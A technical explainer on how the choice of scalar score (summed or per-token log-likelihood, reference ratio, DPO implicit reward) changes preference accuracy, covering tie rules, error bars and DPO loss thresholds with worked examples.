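# How the choice of scalar score changes what preference accuracy says about a language model

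## What preference accuracy is and which scores it can be computed from

Preference accuracy measures how often a language model ranks two responses to the same prompt in the same order as an outside judgement, usually a human one. Researchers use it to check whether training on human preferences has worked and to compare the reward models that guide such training. Computing it requires a single score for each response, but language models have no single built-in score. Evaluators have to choose one, and their choice can determine whether a model's accuracy is above or below the 50% expected by chance. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) tested Zephyr-7B-DPO, a public chat model whose last training stage used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). The model ranked 42% of a set of human-labelled pairs correctly by the log-probability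 of the whole response and 54% by the log-probability per token.

### Pairs, tokens and the definition

A preference pair is a prompt $x$ with a chosen response $y^+$, which the reference judgement prefers, and a rejected response $y^-$. The judgement comes from crowdworkers in Anthropic's helpfulness data, Reddit upvotes in the Stanford Human Preferences set, and GPT-4 in UltraFeedback. The Zephyr figures use pairs from the validation set of AlpacaFarm, which has several human votes per pair.

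A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To score a response that somebody else wrote, an evaluator feeds the model the prompt followed by the response, reads off the probability of each response token given everything before it, and multiplies:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{|y|}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

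Here $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the response and $|y|$ is its length in tokens. The product includes only the probabilities of response tokens, but each of these depends on the prompt. Such products are usually tiny. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about $10^{-60}$. Evaluators therefore take logarithms, which turns the product into a sum.

Suppose now that some rule $s$ gives every prompt and response a number. Li (2026), in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*, defines preference accuracy as a probability over a distribution $P$ of pairs:

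$$A(M,s,P)=\Pr_{(x,y^+,y^-)\sim P}\left[\,s_M(x,y^+)>s_M(x,y^-)\,\right]$$

A benchmark result estimates this quantity from a finite sample. The quantity depends on the model $M$, the score $s$ and the pairs $P$, and a reported figure is hard to interpret unless all three are given. The choice of pairs matters a good deal even when the score is fixed. Li scored Qwen2.5 models by log-likelihood per token and found high agreement on pairs about code and lower agreement on adversarial, refusal and safety pairs. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) raises a related problem for reward models. During reinforcement learning they score only responses from the model being trained, so their accuracy on a benchmark of other models' responses may be misleading.

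### The formulas

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the trained model and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, which is usually the same model before preference training. In an invented preference pair, the chosen response has 40 tokens and the rejected response has 10. The trained model gives them log-probabilities of −40 and −15, and the reference model gives them −45 and −16.

| Score | Formula | Chosen | Rejected | Higher |
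|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed log-likelihood | $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$ | −40 | −15 | rejected |
| Length-normalized log-likelihood | $\frac{1}{\lvert y\rvert}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ | −1.0 | −1.5 | chosen |
| Reference ratio | $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ | +5 | +1 | chosen |
| Implicit reward, with $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta\left[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\right]$ | +0.5 | +0.1 | chosen |

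Some evaluators compute an *energy*, a number that is low when a response is compatible with the prompt, and use its negative as the score. Li uses the negative log-likelihood per token as the energy. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026) adds a version computed from the model's unnormalized outputs.

The summed score penalizes longer answers. Log-probabilities are never above zero, so each further token can only lower the total, and the 40-token answer in the example starts at a heavy disadvantage. Dividing by the length removes this penalty, but Chen and colleagues point out that there is no clear way to sample text from a length-normalized likelihood, so accuracy by that score may be a poor guide to what the model does in use. They report accuracy by both scores.

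Prompt formatting is also part of the score. A chat model normally receives its prompt inside a template that marks the speakers' turns, and this template changes the probability of every token that follows. Li gave base and chat models the same plain prompt so that differences in formatting wouldn't confound the comparison, and checked the scores with the template separately.

### Where the implicit reward comes from

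The reference ratio may look like an arbitrary correction. It comes out of a derivation, which starts from a model of how people choose. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, supposes that every response has a hidden reward $r^*(x,y)$ and that the chance of a person preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference:

$$p^*(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}}{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}+e^{r^*(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\left(r^*(x,y_1)-r^*(x,y_2)\right),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

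Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of one gives 73%, a lead of three gives 95%.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older way of training on preferences, uses this formula to fit an explicit reward model: a language model with an added output layer that returns a number. A second stage then tunes the language model itself, the *policy*, to earn high reward while staying near the reference model:

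$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right)$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over responses that $\pi$ produces. The positive number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting away from the reference model.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known solution of this problem and solve it for the reward. Fix a prompt and divide the objective by $-\beta$. The task is then to minimize the average of $\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}$. Define a new distribution that reweights the reference model by the reward:

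$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. In terms of $\pi_r$, the quantity to minimize equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r)-\log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the first reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi=\pi_r$, so $\pi_r$ is the optimal policy. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

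$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real model, because it sums over every possible response. But $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels. The remaining term is the implicit reward, $\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$. DPO trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, by minimizing $-\log\sigma\left(\hat r_\theta(x,y^+)-\hat r_\theta(x,y^-)\right)$.

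Any model is the optimal policy for its own implicit reward, even if training went badly and that reward is a poor match for what people want, because substituting $\hat r_\theta$ into the formula for $Z(x)$ gives one. The implicit reward leaves out an unknown constant that depends on the prompt, so it can't be used on its own to compare responses to different prompts. A response with an implicit reward of 2 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than a response with an implicit reward of 1 on another.

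Human choices need not follow the Bradley-Terry model. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) proves that when they don't, training on this model finds the Bradley-Terry distribution closest to the real preferences, again measured by KL divergence. How close that is depends on the data. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no single-number score, whether a likelihood or any kind of reward, can order all three pairs correctly, so the best attainable accuracy on them is two out of three.

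### Likelihood accuracy and reward accuracy

Preference accuracy is called *likelihood accuracy* when it is computed from a model's own log-likelihood, summed or per token, and *reward accuracy* when it is computed from a reward. Likelihood accuracy depends on which response is now more probable. For a DPO model, the reward is the implicit one, so reward accuracy depends on which response has gained more probability, or lost less, relative to the reference model. In the invented example, the trained model ranks the pair correctly by implicit reward but incorrectly by summed log-likelihood, because the chosen response gained more probability than the rejected one but is still far less probable.

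Chen and colleagues consider likelihood accuracy the more important of the two in practice, because users receive text sampled from the trained model, not from the ratio. That argument is fair for chat models, but it is weaker when someone uses a DPO model as a reward model to rank responses that other systems wrote, because the ranking then uses the ratio. A high likelihood is also not the same as a preference. Li lists frequency, typical style, length, formatting and tokenization among the things that raise or lower likelihood without making a response better.

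Leaderboards for reward models mostly report reward accuracy. RewardBench, the best-known early one, counts a pair as a win when the model gives the chosen response the higher score. For DPO models, that score is the log-ratio to the reference model (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, 2024). *RMGAP* (2026), a newer benchmark, also uses this log-ratio, summed over tokens. Computing it requires the right reference model, and developers do not always document which one they used. Lambert and colleagues found that DPO models fell to roughly the level of random guessing when scored with a similar but wrong reference model.

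Training logs follow the same convention. The documentation for Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, part of a widely used training library, defines `rewards/accuracies` as the share of examples in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward. By default, the reference model is the model before DPO training. The trainer also logs the average log-probability of the chosen responses and of the rejected responses, but the documentation lists no likelihood accuracy. Likelihood accuracy can't be computed from the two averages, because a few pairs with very large gaps can determine which average is higher even if most pairs have the opposite order. An unqualified "accuracy" for a DPO model is therefore probably a reward accuracy.

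Accuracies in the same table are hard to compare when they are computed from different scores. *AgenticGen* (2026), on generating video advertisements, reports that preference accuracy rose from 50.18% for a model after supervised fine-tuning to 57.41% after DPO. The first figure uses sequence likelihood and the second uses the implicit reward. The switch is understandable because a model that serves as its own reference has an implicit reward of zero for every response, which leaves no ranking to evaluate. But the seven-point gain combines a change of model with a change of score, and the two figures alone cannot separate them. The DPO model's accuracy under sequence likelihood would have shown how much of the gain came from the change of model.

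### Ties

The zero ratio also occurs at the first step of every DPO run that starts from its own reference model. The two models are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and, apart from rounding errors, every pair is a tie. The logged accuracy therefore depends on how ties are counted. Li requires a strictly higher score for the chosen response, which makes the accuracy 0%. Chen and colleagues define likelihood accuracy with "greater than or equal", and the same rule applied to the reward would give 100%. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) and *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) give ties half credit, which produces the sensible answer of 50%.

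The rule for counting ties matters most for models that grade responses on a coarse scale. Once training has moved the model, it hardly affects log-likelihoods and log-ratios, because two such numbers are seldom equal. In *IdeaReward* (2026), a benchmark on research ideas, evaluators restricted to integer ratings often tied on more than 40 to 60% of comparisons, while the paper's own reward models, which return decimals, tied on about 1% or fewer. *IRPM* (2026) reports an average tie rate of 8.2% for a model that grades by rubric. The paper gives ties half credit and reduces their number by averaging eight sampled grades per response. The rule can also change how models rank. On *IsoVRBench* (2026), which tests reward models for video, VisionReward tied on 21% of pairs and ranked seventh when ties counted as errors but second when the benchmark dropped them.

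Human raters can also tie. Chen and colleagues left out the pairs on which AlpacaFarm's raters split evenly. If those pairs are included, and counted as correct only when the model gives both responses nearly equal likelihoods, Zephyr's two accuracies drop from 54% to 42% and from 42% to 36%. Chance accuracy under that rule is no longer 50%. On most subsets of *RewardBench 2* (2025), it is 25%, because a model must pick the one correct response out of four.

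### Sampling error and the comparison of two scores

Each pair counts as a hit or a miss, so the accuracy on $K$ independent pairs obeys Hoeffding's inequality, a bound that holds whatever the true accuracy is:

$$\Pr\left(|\hat A-A|\ge\varepsilon\right)\le 2e^{-2K\varepsilon^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives $\varepsilon=\sqrt{\ln(40)/(2K)}$. For 1,000 pairs, that is 4.3 percentage points either way. In Li's example of 720 hits in 1,000, the true accuracy lies between 67.7% and 76.3% with at least 95% confidence. For an error of five points, 738 pairs are enough, and for an error of two points, 4,612 are enough.

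Hoeffding's bound is conservative. For 1,000 pairs with accuracy near 50%, the usual standard error for a proportion, $\sqrt{\hat A(1-\hat A)/K}$, gives a narrower margin of about 3.1 points either way. For the 5,120 RewardBench pairs that Li used, Hoeffding's bound gives a margin of 1.9 points, while resampling the data gave 1.2 to 1.3.

Both calculations assume that pairs are independent, but pairs in preference datasets often aren't. UltraFeedback has four responses per prompt, and results for pairs that share a prompt tend to be correlated. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends computing standard errors that treat each such group as a cluster. On a reading-comprehension test with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error was three times the naive one. None of these formulas accounts for wrong labels, contaminated test data or a poorly chosen score.

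Comparing two scores calls for a different calculation, because both run over the same pairs. Checking whether two separate error bars overlap throws away the information about which pairs each score got right. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) makes the point for leaderboards, where in general no single error bar per model can serve every comparison. Miller advises taking the difference item by item and computing the standard error of those differences. He had two models in mind, but the arithmetic carries over to two scores of one model. Let $b$ be the share of pairs that only the first score ranks correctly and $c$ the share that only the second does. The difference in accuracy is $b-c$, and for $K$ independent pairs its standard error is

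$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{K}}$$

$b$ and $c$ count only the pairs on which the two scores disagree. When comparing two models, the paired error is usually smaller than the unpaired one because the same items tend to be hard for both. This may not hold when comparing two scores of one model. If the chosen responses are much longer than the rejected ones, the summed and per-token scores may favor different responses on many pairs, which makes $b+c$ large.

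Suppose the Zephyr figures rested on 1,000 independent pairs. The standard error of the 12-point gap would be 1.0 point if the summed score were right only where the per-token score was also right. It would be 3.1 points if the two scores were never right on the same pair, giving a 95% interval of ±6 points. Chen and colleagues sampled at most 1,000 examples and then removed the human ties, so the real number of pairs is probably smaller, but even with 300 pairs the interval would be at most ±11 points. The gap between the two scores is therefore reliable. It is much less certain that the per-token score beats a coin flip, because its unrounded accuracy is 54.3% and Hoeffding's margin of 4.3 points for a full 1,000 pairs would already lower that to 50%.

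## Which scores must agree and which can disagree

Chen and colleagues had to measure the 12-point gap between Zephyr's two accuracies, but we can work out with algebra whether two scores can give different accuracies. Some scores give the same accuracy as each other for every model and dataset. Others can differ, and a short condition on each pair determines when they do.

### Changes that cannot affect accuracy

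Preference accuracy depends only on the order of two scores. If $g$ is a strictly increasing function, then $g(s(x,y^+))>g(s(x,y^-))$ exactly when $s(x,y^+)>s(x,y^-)$, so replacing the score $s$ with $g(s)$ doesn't change the accuracy. Both responses in a pair share a prompt, so $g$ can differ from prompt to prompt. For example, an evaluator can exponentiate the scores, multiply them by a positive number, or add a constant that depends on the prompt.

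The full DPO reward, $\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$, multiplies the reference ratio by $\beta$ and adds a term that depends only on the prompt. Neither change affects the order of two responses to the same prompt, so the reference ratio and the implicit reward have identical accuracy on any set of pairs if they use the same reference model. Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. Equivalent rewards give the same Bradley-Terry preference probabilities and lead to the same optimal policy. Multiplying by $\beta$ preserves the order of the responses but changes the probabilities.

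Suppose the reference ratio of the chosen response exceeds that of the rejected one by 2 nats (natural-log units, each a factor of about 2.7 in probability). With $\beta=0.1$ the reward gap is 0.2, which implies a 55% chance that a person prefers the chosen response. With $\beta=1$ the reward gap is 2, which implies 88%. The pair is a hit either way, but the two values would give different results in a calibration check, which groups pairs by this implied percentage and compares it with how often people agreed. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes such a check for reward models. Here $\beta$ changes only in the scoring formula. Training with another $\beta$ produces another model, whose accuracy may well differ.

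Several scores with different names also rank responses in the same order. Chen and colleagues define length-normalized likelihood as $\pi(y\mid x)^{1/|y|}$, the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Its logarithm is the length-normalized log-likelihood. Perplexity is the reciprocal of the geometric mean, so ranking by low perplexity gives the same order. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) multiplies the length-normalized log-likelihood by a positive constant to get a reward for training without a reference model. ORPO, another such method, uses the log-odds of the geometric mean $p$, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which rises whenever $p$ does.

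Tolerances for ties are an exception because they depend on the size of the difference between two scores as well as its sign. On pairs where human raters tied, Chen and colleagues treat two likelihoods as equal if they differ by less than 0.01. If the code applied that rule to summed likelihoods, nearly every tied pair would count as correct, since the probability of a response of ordinary length is far below 0.01. Including the ties would then have raised Zephyr's summed accuracy, but it fell. The code therefore probably compared log-likelihoods, which rarely differ by less than 0.01.

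### Four scores on one pair

Dividing by length and subtracting a reference model's log-likelihood can both change which response scores higher, because length and reference log-likelihood can differ between two responses to the same prompt. In an invented example, the chosen response has 20 tokens, with a log-likelihood of −30 under the trained model and −36 under the reference model. The rejected response has 10 tokens, with log-likelihoods of −20 and −24. The rejected response has the higher log-likelihood under the trained model, but the chosen response scores higher after dividing by length (−1.5 against −2) or subtracting the reference log-likelihood (6 against 4).

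| Score | Chosen | Rejected | Higher | Training methods that use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed log-likelihood | −30 | −20 | rejected | SLiC-HF, Contrastive Preference Optimization |
| Length-normalized log-likelihood | −1.5 | −2.0 | chosen | RRHF, SimPO, ORPO |
| Reference ratio | +6 | +4 | chosen | DPO, IPO, KTO |
| Reference ratio per token | +0.30 | +0.40 | rejected | – |

The last column follows a list of training objectives in Meng and colleagues, none of which uses the per-token ratio.

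Each row is true of the same two models and the same text. As a complete response, the rejected one is about 22,000 times as probable as the chosen one, but the chosen response has a higher typical token probability, 0.22 against 0.14. Training multiplied the probability of the chosen response by about 400 and that of the rejected response by about 55, but the gain per token was 35% for the chosen response and 49% for the rejected one. On a dataset of such pairs, two of the scores would have an accuracy of 0% and the other two 100%.

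### When length changes the order

Let $a^+$ and $a^-$ be the average cost per token of the chosen and rejected responses, meaning the length-normalized log-likelihood with its sign reversed, and let $n^+$ and $n^-$ be the token counts. The summed score picks the chosen response when $n^+a^+<n^-a^-$, and the per-token score picks it when $a^+<a^-$. If the chosen response is the longer one, the two scores disagree exactly when

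$$1<\frac{a^-}{a^+}<\frac{n^+}{n^-}.$$

In the example, the ratio of negative log-probabilities is 1.33 and the length ratio is 2, so the scores disagree. If the rejected response is longer, the same condition applies with the plus and minus signs swapped. If the responses have equal length, the scores cannot disagree.

When the two scores disagree, the per-token score always picks the longer response and the summed score the shorter one. This is because a shorter response with a higher log-probability per token also has a higher total log-probability, so both scores pick it. If every chosen response in a dataset is longer than the rejected one, the per-token score gets right every pair that the summed score does, so its accuracy is at least as high. If every chosen response is shorter, its accuracy is no higher than the summed score's. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that people usually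 prefer longer responses. That fits the direction of the Zephyr gap, but the same model could show the opposite gap on data where people preferred shorter responses.

Dividing by length affects the reference ratio differently because the ratio can be positive or negative. If one response gained probability during training and the other lost some, dividing by length cannot reverse their order. If both gained, division shrinks the longer response's gain more, which is why the chosen response no longer scores higher in the last row of the table. If both lost probability, division shrinks the longer response's loss more, which raises its score relative to the shorter one's. Chen and colleagues note that other researchers have seen DPO lower the probability of both responses. Dividing the ratio by length could therefore favor short responses at one checkpoint and long ones at another.

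Meng and colleagues point out that the ordinary reference ratio already removes part of the length penalty. The reference model's log-likelihood also falls with every extra token, so subtracting it cancels much of the fall in the trained model's log-likelihood. In the example, the longer response scores 10 nats lower than the shorter one under the trained model and 12 nats lower under the reference model, so it scores 2 nats higher on the ratio. The cancellation is rarely complete, because training does not change every token's probability equally.

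### When the reference model changes the order

Write the margin of each model in summed log-likelihood as

$$\delta_\theta=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)},\qquad \delta_{\mathrm{ref}}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}.$$

The summed likelihood ranks the pair correctly when $\delta_\theta>0$, and the reference ratio does so when $\delta_\theta>\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The two scores disagree when $\delta_\theta$ lies between zero and $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

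If the reference model ranks the pair incorrectly, the scores disagree when $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}<\delta_\theta<0$. Training has reduced the error without removing it, so the pair is a hit under the ratio and a miss under the likelihood. The invented pair is an example, with $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}=-12$ and $\delta_\theta=-10$. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this region the "undesirable solution space" in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. If the reference model ranks the pair correctly, the scores disagree when $0<\delta_\theta<\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Training has then narrowed the margin without reversing the ranking, so the pair is a miss under the ratio even though the trained model still ranks it correctly.

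Training often starts from a reference model that ranks the pair wrongly. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) computed $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ on the UltraFeedback training pairs for three reference models based on Llama-3-8B. Stronger references had fewer negative margins, but even one already trained with SimPO had a negative margin on about 45% of the pairs.

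Reward accuracy alone therefore says little about likelihood accuracy. A pair that the reference model ranks correctly by likelihood, and on which the ratio is also correct, must be correct by the trained model's likelihood. A pair that fails on both counts must be incorrect. Leaving ties aside, it follows that

$$A_{\mathrm{ratio}}+A_{\mathrm{ref}}-1\;\le\;A_{\mathrm{likelihood}}\;\le\;A_{\mathrm{ratio}}+A_{\mathrm{ref}},$$

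where $A_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model's own likelihood accuracy. For a reward accuracy of 70% and a reference model at 45%, the trained model's likelihood accuracy could be anything from 15% to 100%.

The extreme case is the untrained model. Its log-ratio to itself is zero for every response, however strongly it favors one over another, so we can't infer its likelihood accuracy from these scores.

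A very small amount of training can change reward accuracy a lot. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) derives the DPO gradient for a simplified model in which the log-ratio is linear in some features of the response, apart from a constant for each prompt. Starting from zero, one gradient step on a single pair gives that pair a margin of $\tfrac12\eta\beta^2\lVert\phi(x,y^+)-\phi(x,y^-)\rVert^2$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\phi$ the features. This margin is positive for any step size, unless the two responses have identical features. If the pairs did not interfere with one another, one tiny step would raise reward accuracy on the training set to 100%, while likelihood accuracy would barely change, because a tiny step can only reverse rankings that were almost tied.

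### How far the DPO loss has to fall

Chen and colleagues turn the condition on the reference model into a threshold for the loss. Let $c=-\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ be the number of nats by which the reference model favors the rejected response. The DPO loss on the pair is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta(\delta_\theta+c)\right).$$

This loss falls whenever $\delta_\theta$ rises. The likelihood ranking becomes correct at $\delta_\theta=0$ (the theorem counts a tie as correct), where the loss equals $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. Any lower loss means a larger $\delta_\theta$, and any higher loss a smaller one. So the model ranks the pair correctly by summed likelihood if and only if

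$$\mathcal{L}\le-\log\sigma(\beta c)=\log\left(1+e^{-\beta c}\right).$$

Every pair starts at a loss of $\log 2\approx0.693$, because the ratio starts at zero. The loss that a pair has to reach depends on the reference model. These are the values for $\beta=0.1$, together with the weight $\sigma(-\beta(\delta_\theta+c))$ that scales the pair's gradient, taken at the point where the ranking changes:

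| Reference model favors | $c$ | Loss at which the ranking changes | Gradient weight there |
|---|---|---|---|
| chosen by 10 nats | −10 | 1.313 | 0.73 |
| neither | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| rejected by 10 nats | 10 | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| rejected by 12 nats | 12 | 0.263 | 0.23 |
| rejected by 50 nats | 50 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |

In the invented pair, $c=12$ and the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.598, still well above the 0.263 needed for a correct ranking. Chen and colleagues also prove, as a sanity check, that a loss of at most 0.6 guarantees a correct ranking if the reference model already ranked the pair correctly. The invented pair meets this bound but is still in the wrong order, so the guarantee fails without the condition on the reference model. With that condition, any loss up to 0.693 would give the same guarantee.

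The same loss can therefore occur with a correct ranking on one pair and an incorrect one on another. With $\beta=0.1$, a loss of 0.5 means that training has moved the margin by 4.3 nats. That is enough to correct the ranking if the reference model favored the rejected response by 4 nats, but not if it favored it by 5. A smaller $\beta$ brings the loss threshold closer to the starting loss (0.474 for $c=50$ and $\beta=0.01$), but the margin still has to move by 50 nats.

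The gradient weight in the table starts at one half for every pair and shrinks as the trained model's margin rises above the reference margin. It can become small while the model still favors the rejected response, which Yuan and colleagues call "premature satisfaction". In their example, $\beta=1$, the reference margin is −3 and the trained model's margin has reached −1, so the weight has already fallen to 0.119. A loss without the reference term would give this pair a weight of 0.73. They propose changing DPO to treat negative reference margins as zero.

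Yang and colleagues describe the same region as a trap in which policies can get stuck. In their geometric picture, the DPO loss divided by $\beta$ approaches $\max(0,\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}-\delta_\theta)$ as $\beta$ grows. This limit is zero once the trained model's margin reaches the reference margin, even if both are negative. The trap's severity depends on $\beta c$. The weight never reaches zero, and in the table, more than half of the initial weight remains when the ranking changes for a 10-nat error, compared with about one seventy-fifth for a 50-nat error. In the training runs that Chen and colleagues followed, few rankings changed before the model began to overfit.

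IPO, a variant of DPO with a squared loss, can reach zero loss and still rank a pair incorrectly. It minimizes $\left(\delta_\theta-\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$, so it targets a fixed lead of $\frac{1}{2\tau}$ over the reference margin. With $\tau=0.1$, that lead is 5 nats. On the invented pair, where $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}=-12$, the loss would reach zero at $\delta_\theta=-7$. Chen and colleagues prove in general that zero loss implies an incorrect ranking if the reference model favors the rejected response by more than $\frac{1}{2\tau}$.

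### What perfect training would achieve

DPO, too, can leave a pair in the wrong order after perfect training on perfect data. Let $\alpha$ be the true share of people who prefer the chosen response. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap between the two responses is $\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$. Substituting this gap into the optimal policy $\pi^*$ for the KL-penalized objective gives the formula of Chen and colleagues:

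$$\frac{\pi^*(y^+\mid x)}{\pi^*(y^-\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

In logarithms, the ideal margin is $-c+\frac1\beta\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$, which is positive exactly when $\alpha>\sigma(\beta c)$. With $\beta=0.1$, a reference error of 10 nats requires more than 73.1% of people to prefer the chosen response, and an error of 50 nats requires more than 99.3%. This is the loss threshold in another form, because $e^{-\mathcal{L}}$ is the preference probability that the trained model implies, and a likelihood ranking changes when that probability reaches $\sigma(\beta c)$.

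For the invented pair, 76.9% of people must prefer the chosen response for the ideal policy to favor it. If 75% prefer it, the preference term adds 11.0 nats to a starting margin of −12, and the ideal policy still favors the rejected response by 1 nat. But the policy's implicit reward ranks the pair correctly, with a gap of $\log 3\approx1.1$.

The substitution that leads from the optimal policy to the DPO loss is an identity, and it holds whichever response the policy favors. Cases like this therefore do not support the conclusion Yang and colleagues draw from them, that DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback are equivalent only if the optimal policy favors the chosen response on every pair. Chen and colleagues derive the same optimum for both methods. DPO does have a difficulty when each pair comes with a single label, as in most datasets, because it cannot distinguish a 75%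 preference from a unanimous one on that pair. The loss then keeps falling as the margin grows without limit. At that limit the ranking would always be correct, but no actual run reaches it.

The ideal policy's accuracy is the share of pairs that satisfy the formula. The released models that Chen and colleagues examined fall far short of it. The calculation needs a value for $\alpha$, but AlpacaFarm has only four votes per pair. A unanimous vote taken at face value gives $\alpha=1$ and an infinite margin, so Chen and colleagues assume a share of 0.001 for the losing side. At $\beta=0.1$, a unanimous vote can then overcome a reference error of up to 69 nats. Laplace's rule of succession, a more cautious estimate, gives $\alpha=5/6$ and lowers that limit to 16 nats. The ideal accuracy of a weakly aligned reference model could depend heavily on this choice.

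Their version for length-normalized likelihood has a further problem. The per-token log-likelihood of the ideal policy is

$$\frac{1}{|y|}\log\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{|y|}\left[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)+\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}-\log Z(x)\right].$$

When the responses differ in length, length normalization divides $\log Z(x)$ by a different number for each, so the constant no longer cancels, and nobody can compute it. Chen and colleagues instead put length-normalized reference likelihoods into their formula and leave the preference term undivided. Suppose both responses have 100 tokens and the reference model gives the rejected one a log-likelihood 20 nats higher, or 0.2 per token. With $\alpha=0.75$ and $\beta=0.1$, the ideal policy still favors the rejected response by 9 nats, or 0.09 per token. The substituted formula gives $-0.2+11.0=+10.8$, so the pair is counted as correct. For responses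 of equal length, this substitution can only overstate the ideal accuracy. The figures for summed likelihood do not have this problem.

Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, extend the result to ranked lists of responses and to a family of training losses called f-RPO. These losses estimate how far the distribution of higher-ranked responses differs from that of lower-ranked ones. Under the theorem's assumptions, the optimal implicit reward never contradicts the true ranking, although it may produce ties. The policy's likelihood has to meet a further condition. For two neighbors in the ranking, let $\Delta$ be the gap between their optimal implicit rewards and let $b$ be the number of nats by which the reference model favors the lower-ranked response. Then

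$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_{\mathrm{higher}}\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_{\mathrm{lower}}\mid x)}=\frac{\Delta}{\beta}-b.$$

The likelihood order is therefore correct whenever $\beta\le\Delta/b$, and for any $\beta$ if the reference model has no bias against the better response. Setting $\Delta=\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$ and $b=c$ gives the condition for DPO. For the invented pair with 75% agreement, $\beta$ must be at most 0.092, so the usual value of 0.1 is slightly too large.

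A guarantee for a whole dataset is much more demanding, because $\beta$ must satisfy the condition for every prompt and every pair of neighbors. A single pair with a small quality gap and a strongly biased reference model pushes the permitted $\beta$ toward zero. The guarantee is weaker still for the loss based on total variation distance, one of the two that performed best in the paper's experiments. The optimal reward under that loss depends only on whether a response is more typical of the higher-ranked or the lower-ranked distribution. Most neighbors in a list of five therefore have the same reward, which leaves the reference model's bias between them uncorrected. The theorem also concerns summed likelihood, whereas Haldar and colleagues evaluate their trained models by likelihood per token, so their evaluations do not test it directly.

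### Why nobody can sample from the per-token average

The summed log-likelihood of a response $y$ is the log of $\pi(y\mid x)$, the product of its token probabilities. If the product includes the marker that ends the response, $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a model sampling one token at a time from its predicted probabilities produces exactly $y$. Without the marker, it is the probability that the output begins with $y$. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) adds that these probabilities form a distribution over complete responses only if the model puts no probability on text that never ends. Otherwise, the probabilities of finite responses add up to less than one.

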